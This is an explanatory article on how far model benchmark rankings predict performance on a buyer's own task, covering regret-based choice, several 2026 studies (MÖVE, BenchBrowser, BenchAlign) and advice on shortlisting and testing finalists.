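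Plain averages also do nearly as well as more elaborate methods. Lin and Lin tested how well an overall ranking predicted the rankings on benchmarks they had left out. For models with at least three scores on a set of ten well-known benchmarks, the average ρ was 0.83 for plain averaging of standardised scores and 0.84 for their full method. With sparser data, the gap was larger, at 0.77 against 0.80. Reducing the weight of similar benchmarks made rankings more stable but didn't clearly improve these predictions.

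An average is less useful to a buyer who needs one skill, because it can hide how models differ on that skill. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate on HELM Lite in 2023, but Liang and colleagues found the much smaller Yi-34B was best at answering questions about stories.

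## How well a benchmark ranking picks a model for another task

Whether buyers consult one benchmark or average twenty, most of them end up with a single model. Ranking agreement covers the whole list, so it is only an indirect guide to how good that one choice will be. A more direct measure is the cost of the choice, which is how far the chosen model falls short of the best available model on the buyer's own task:

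cost = a(best) − a(chosen)

Here *a* is a model's score on that task. Statisticians call the difference between the best available model's score and the chosen model's score simple regret. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge methods of choosing a vision-language model, because the user will normally run only the top-ranked model.

A benchmark with a higher rank correlation can still lead to a worse choice of model. Suppose five models score 81, 60, 59, 58 and 57 on the buyer's task, and the buyer picks the model that a benchmark ranks first. If the benchmark swaps the top two and gets every other pair right, τ is 0.8, but the chosen model scores 21 points below the best one. The buyer would get the best model from a benchmark that ranks it first and reverses the other four, even though τ is then −0.2.

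### The expected cost with ten candidates

That example is extreme, but the typical loss in task score is easy to estimate when scores are normally distributed. If scores on the benchmark and the task are standardised and have correlation r, a model that scores x on the benchmark has an expected score of rx on the task. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top of ten models on the benchmark should be about 1.54r standard deviations above the mean on the task.

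| | r = 0.73 | r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's top model, on the task | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| Best model for the task | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Expected cost | 0.42 | 0.92 |

On average, a buyer who picks the top model on the benchmark gets a share r, equal to the correlation, of the improvement over a random pick that would come from knowing every model's performance on the task. That share is nearly three quarters when r = 0.73 and well under half when r = 0.40. It doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

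The correlation of 0.73 for the broad list matches the average between benchmarks across the 61 zero-shot models, and the one-factor model gives 0.40 for a shortlist with half the spread in general ability. On tests where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in Ilić and Gignac's data, the broad list's top scorer on the benchmark scores about 8 points below the best candidate on the other task, on average. On the shortlist, the standard deviation shrinks to about 13 points, but the gap grows to about 12. Trusting one benchmark can therefore lead to a larger gap on a shortlist, although the candidates are more alike, because the benchmark doesn't measure most of their remaining differences. Both estimates assume ten candidates with independent strengths. Versions of one model share many of their strengths, so the gap would be smaller on a shortlist of close relatives.

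### Commonsense benchmarks and eight related tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested how well model rankings on widely used benchmarks carry over to other tasks. They ran 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four benchmarks of everyday common sense (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social-IQA and PIQA), on a cleaned or reworded version of each, and on eight other tasks that should need similar reasoning. They scored every task by the average log-probability of the given answers. On four tasks, they also corrected for labels that a model favours regardless of the question.

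On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six to seven places. For two unrelated rankings of n models, the expected difference is (n² − 1)/(3n), which is 7.7 places for 23 models, so the benchmarks did only a little better than chance. The benchmarks' average ρ ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 when the researchers scored the tasks by accuracy, and from 0.08 to 0.21 when they used macro-F1, which gives every answer category equal weight. PIQA had the highest average, and its ρ of 0.38 corresponds to an r of about 0.39, close to the weaker case in the table above.

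The top of the ranking carried over poorly too. Gevers and Daelemans divided the number of models in both top threes by the number in either, so two lists that share one model score 0.2. No benchmark averaged more than 0.25, while unrelated rankings would average about 0.08. Someone who picked the top three models from one of these benchmarks would typically get about one of the top three for the task.

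The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. WinoGrande's ranking correlated at ρ = 0.88 with the ranking on False Beliefs, a test of whether a model can tell what a person wrongly believes. To see which tasks the benchmarks could predict performance on for unfamiliar models, the researchers fitted a prediction rule to five model families and applied it to the sixth, repeating this for each family. The rule used model size, scores on three benchmarks of other skills, and the commonsense scores.

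| Task | Questions | What the model must work out | Better than predicting the average score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a person wrongly believes | Yes |
| TRIP | 100 | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | Yes |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | Yes, modestly |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker implies without stating it | Only on macro-F1 |
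| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | Only on macro-F1 |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a conversation | Yes, on accuracy |
| SARC7 | 100 | Which kind of sarcasm a remark contains | No |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | No |

The best rule explained 48% of the variance in accuracy on False Beliefs and 45% on TRIP. Without the commonsense scores, the rule did worse on False Beliefs than predicting the average for every model. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that accuracy on these two tasks is the easiest to predict because they resemble the benchmarks in form, with the model picking the option that is consistent with a described situation. Implicature depends more on a speaker's intentions, and several benchmarks had significant negative correlations with it on macro-F1.

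The cleaned-up benchmarks predicted the tasks no better than the originals. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, was much worse than WinoGrande at predicting results on False Beliefs, with a ρ of 0.35. Removing faulty questions may make a benchmark fairer without making it a better predictor of performance on other tasks.

The study's averages are hard to apply directly, partly because its task sets are small. CEI has only 31 questions, so the standard error of a model's accuracy can reach 9 points, enough to change the order of similar models even if the benchmark ranked them perfectly. The larger sets are less affected by this, but Presupposition, the largest, is still much less predictable than False Beliefs.

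The list also mixes nine base models with 14 instruction-tuned ones. The base models all belong to the Pythia and OPT families, from 2022 and 2023, while the instruction-tuned models are mostly newer, so the effects of age, family and instruction tuning are almost impossible to separate. A benchmark can look like a good predictor just because it ranks old base models below new chat models, and it can look useless for a task whose format suits base models. When the researchers controlled for size, family and the three other benchmarks, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, that is weak evidence that no such connection exists.

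### A German test for public offices

Models' ranks can also change a lot when the task stays the same and only the documents change. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for the German public sector, partly on summarising four sets of documents. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two of the sets and 27th on Swiss court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B ranked between second and fourth on three sets and 24th on the court decisions. For most pairs of sets, ρ was between 0.75 and 0.83, but it was only 0.46 between the court decisions and a set of ministry publications.

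A similar case in question answering has a clearer cause. Qwen3 4B, a small model, ranked first on questions about passages of a few hundred words but 20th on legal questions with accompanying texts averaging about 5,500 words. The researchers read its answers and found systematic mistakes on the long texts. When a company chooses a model to answer questions about insurance policies, the length of the policies may matter as much as their subject.

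But models far apart in rank can be close in quality. In the overall ranking for question answering, first place scored 0.704 and tenth place 0.689, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others. The top group for topic extraction had seven models, and summarisation was the only task where the top group had just one. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading most ranks as broad tiers. A public office that picked the tenth model for question answering would lose very little quality and might save a lot on price or energy use, which varied 63-fold per query across the models.

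Scores that bunch at the top like this aren't normally distributed, so the worked example would overstate how much worse a wrong choice would be here. The bunching also explains some of the movement in rank. In a separate check with 15 models, rewording the prompt moved some models by up to seven places on the overall summarisation score, although a typical model's score varied by only 0.034.

Dalerci and colleagues also asked whether public datasets alone would have been enough. For summarisation, the ranking from public datasets had a ρ of 0.91 with the full ranking and shared seven of its top ten models. For question answering, ρ was 0.88 and the rankings shared six of the top ten. Agreement between public and in-house data must be lower than this, because the full rankings include the public datasets. Some in-house datasets are also very small, one with only 40 documents, so part of the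 difference is noise.

### Better rankings that led to worse choices

Kwon and colleagues directly measured how far a chosen model falls short of the best one. They used 43 vision-language models that sort pictures into named classes without training on the task. For each of 22 target tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, they gave a selection method the models' accuracy on the other tasks and a written description of the target, but no pictures from it. The method then ranked the models, and the researchers compared its first choice with the model that performed best on the target.

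They compared six methods by the quality of the model each one chose and by two measures of ranking quality. The ranking measures were the share of the true top five that a method included in its own top five, and Kendall's τ for the models in both top fives. Methods that did better on these measures tended to choose worse models. The correlation between ranking quality and choice quality was −0.83 for the top-five share and −0.47 for τ.

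With only six methods, a τ of −0.47 could easily arise by chance. The methods also had different aims. Earlier researchers had tuned theirs to produce good rankings, while Kwon and colleagues designed two of the six to minimise cost. The conflict was milder on individual tasks. When two methods differed, the one with the better top-five share also made the better choice about 74% of the time, compared with about 57% for the one with the better τ. When the method that scored better on the ranking measure made the worse choice, the average loss was 3.3 points for the top-five share and 2.5 for τ. So a better ranking doesn't usually lead to a worse choice, but τ among the leading models is a poor way to tell which method will choose well.

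### The case for the closest benchmark

Many people would say that no single ranking suits every task because models have different strengths. On this view, a buyer who needs a model for mathematics should look at a mathematics benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trace the view to several other research groups, some of which think disagreement between benchmarks is useful information about those strengths.

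The one-factor model gives a standard that the closest benchmark has to meet. If benchmarks correlate with one another and with the task at r, the average of k benchmarks correlates with the task at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.73, the average of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.82 with the task. A single benchmark is a better guide only if it shares enough with the task, beyond general ability, to exceed that correlation. In the 61-model study, two benchmarks from the same category had an average τ of 0.57, equivalent to an r of about 0.78, so a typical benchmark from the right category would do slightly worse than an average of five ordinary ones. The two ARC tests, which share both subject and form, had an equivalent r of about 0.98. On a shortlist with r = 0.40, the average of five reaches only 0.55, so a well-matched benchmark can more easily be the better guide.

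Gevers and Daelemans found further support for Zhang and colleagues' objection that benchmarks of the same skill often disagree. They grouped their tasks into social, pragmatic and physical reasoning, and expected Social-IQA, for example, to predict the social tasks best. Across all the groups, however, benchmarks correlated less with the tasks they supposedly matched than with the others.

Zhang and colleagues also object that no benchmark matches an application exactly, but neither does an average of unrelated benchmarks, so the choice depends on which is closer to the task. They add that developers can't release a separate model for every use, so they need some measure of general quality. That is a good reason for developers to want consistent rankings, but a buyer with one task doesn't need them.

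Kwon and colleagues tested the strategy on their picture tasks. They scored the similarity between tasks by the type of picture, the meaning of the class names and how finely the classes divide the subject. Each other task s then received a weight

w(s) = exp(S(s)/λ) / Σ exp(S(u)/λ)

where S is its similarity to the target, the sum runs over all the other tasks u, and a smaller λ concentrates the weight on the most similar tasks. The method chooses the model with the lowest weighted average cost, which is the same as the highest weighted average accuracy.

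| Basis for the choice | Average cost in points |
|---|---|
| All other tasks, weighted by similarity | 4.66 |
| All other tasks, weighted equally | 5.83 |
| Only the most similar task | 6.43 |
| ImageNet alone | 7.23 |
| The same similarity weights, assigned to tasks at random | 9.08 |
| A few of the most similar tasks | 9.31 |

Using only the closest task was worse than a plain average, and giving similar tasks more weight was better than either. The order of the table isn't entirely believable, since it's unclear why using a few similar tasks should be so much worse than using either one task or all of them. With 22 targets, a couple of bad choices can move an average by a point or more. The definition of similarity also mattered. When the researchers defined it only by the meaning of the class names, the loss was 6.52, so matching by subject alone didn't help.

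### BenchBrowser: finding relevant questions

A buyer can pick out individual benchmark questions that resemble the task. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this that covers about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark collections. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions for it. The tool then finds real benchmark questions with similar meaning, and the same language model removes the obviously irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

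Ten practitioners judged the results, scoring each question 1 if relevant, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if not. The average score was 0.70 for tasks that practitioners had made up, such as creating charts with a particular programming library. It was as high as 0.96 for academic subjects, but for those, people checked only the ten searches that a language model had rated best.

The tool can show a buyer that a benchmark covers the task badly. About 87% of the results for writing a function in Python were relevant, compared with 10% for writing one in Go. A company that programs in Go would therefore learn little about its task from a general "coding" score. A language model judged which results were relevant, but a simple keyword search showed the same kind of gaps.

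Finding relevant questions doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on the retrieved questions and on an established benchmark for the same use. The two rankings agreed for some uses and were partly reversed for others. For example, the top models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge ranked near the bottom on retrieved questions about Hinduism that asked for the most likely continuation of a text.

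The researchers read the questions and found three main causes. Sometimes the answer format or scoring rule differed, as with Hinduism. Sometimes two tests used the same term for different skills. "Solving puzzles", for example, meant counting coloured objects in one test and helping with a crossword in the other. And some questions asked for a skill directly, such as writing a short program, while others embedded it in a realistic situation, such as discussing a program in a job interview. With only eight models, the result for any one use is imprecise, but a buyer can still use the three causes as a checklist when inspecting the retrieved questions.

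### BenchAlign: reweighting questions to match a preference

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, let data determine which questions are relevant. Their method, BenchAlign, starts with some models whose order on the target task is already known. It gives each benchmark question a weight, so that model i's score is

sᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + …

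where xᵢ₁ is its result on question 1, and so on. For every pair in which the target ranking prefers model i to model j, training adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)). The penalty is large when the weighted score puts j ahead, so the weights shift towards questions that order the models correctly.

The researchers used results for more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had no large set of human rankings, so they simulated one with reward models, which are programs trained to predict which replies people or another language model would prefer. The reward models scored replies for helpfulness or honesty on a benchmark that BenchAlign didn't use. The researchers then trained the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, using four target rankings and three size limits.

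| Ranking based on | ρ with the target, all 12 tests | Wrongly ordered pairs in 100, one helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks combined | 0.04 to 0.37 | 40 |
| The single task that best matched the target | 0.27 to 0.54 | 32 |
| Reweighted questions | 0.33 to 0.73 | 24 |

The last column is for models with at least 30 billion parameters. Here a single well-chosen task clearly beat the combined score, the opposite of the result for picture tasks. This makes sense because most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, which had little to do with how the reward models judged helpfulness. Gutierrez and colleagues also picked the best task by its measured agreement with the target, while Kwon and colleagues had to choose from a description alone. Choosing a benchmark by its measured agreement seems much safer than choosing it by its label.

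That measurement is hard to obtain. In its basic form, BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to reach its best results. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found the right 20 only by trying many groups. They could not identify them in advance from model family or generation. The method also worked worst when the original benchmarks had almost no correlation with the target, so it can't make up for irrelevant questions.

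A buyer who has ranked 20 candidates on the real task can take the best of them. Reweighting would mainly help later, when new models come out and testing each one privately would be expensive. The results with simulated preferences suggest this could work, but nobody has yet shown that it does for a company with 20 test results of its own.

### Which ranking suits which decision

Zhang recommends direct evaluation for a company that will use a model as released. The German results suggest looking for a benchmark that resembles the company's task in document length and form of answer, even if the subject is different. An insurance company might learn more from a test on long contracts than from short trivia questions about insurance. A company should look at scores as well as ranks, because a model ten places lower may be almost as good.

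If the company will train the model, rankings from train-before-test are the better guide. The same applies to a developer who has several partly trained versions and can finish training only one. If no such ranking exists, perplexity can help eliminate much weaker base models. Zhang and colleagues found that, after training, the models' average perplexity on three text collections and their average score on the 24 benchmarks had a τ of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the models as released. These figures cover models of very different sizes, and in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, perplexity was misleading for comparing versions of equal size.

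Benchmarks are more useful for discarding weak candidates than for picking a winner. Suppose the buyer keeps the top two or three of the ten models from the earlier example and tests them on the real task. If that test is accurate, the expected results, in standard deviations above the mean, are approximately as follows.

| Method | r = 0.73 | r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the benchmark's top model | 1.12 | 0.62 |
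| Test the benchmark's top two | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| Test the benchmark's top three | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Test all ten | 1.54 | 1.54 |

With r = 0.73, testing the benchmark's top three models recovers about four fifths of the performance lost by relying on the benchmark alone. With r = 0.40, it recovers about two thirds, and a fourth or fifth candidate would still be worth testing. The best of three models picked at random would average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so even a weak benchmark improves the shortlist considerably.

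The private test can be small. Suppose two finalists answer the same 200 questions from real customers, and only one of them is right on 40 of those questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 3 points, so a lead of less than about 6 points could be chance. If the test can't separate the models, the buyer may still pick the slightly worse one, but would probably lose only a few points, so it is reasonable to choose on price or speed.
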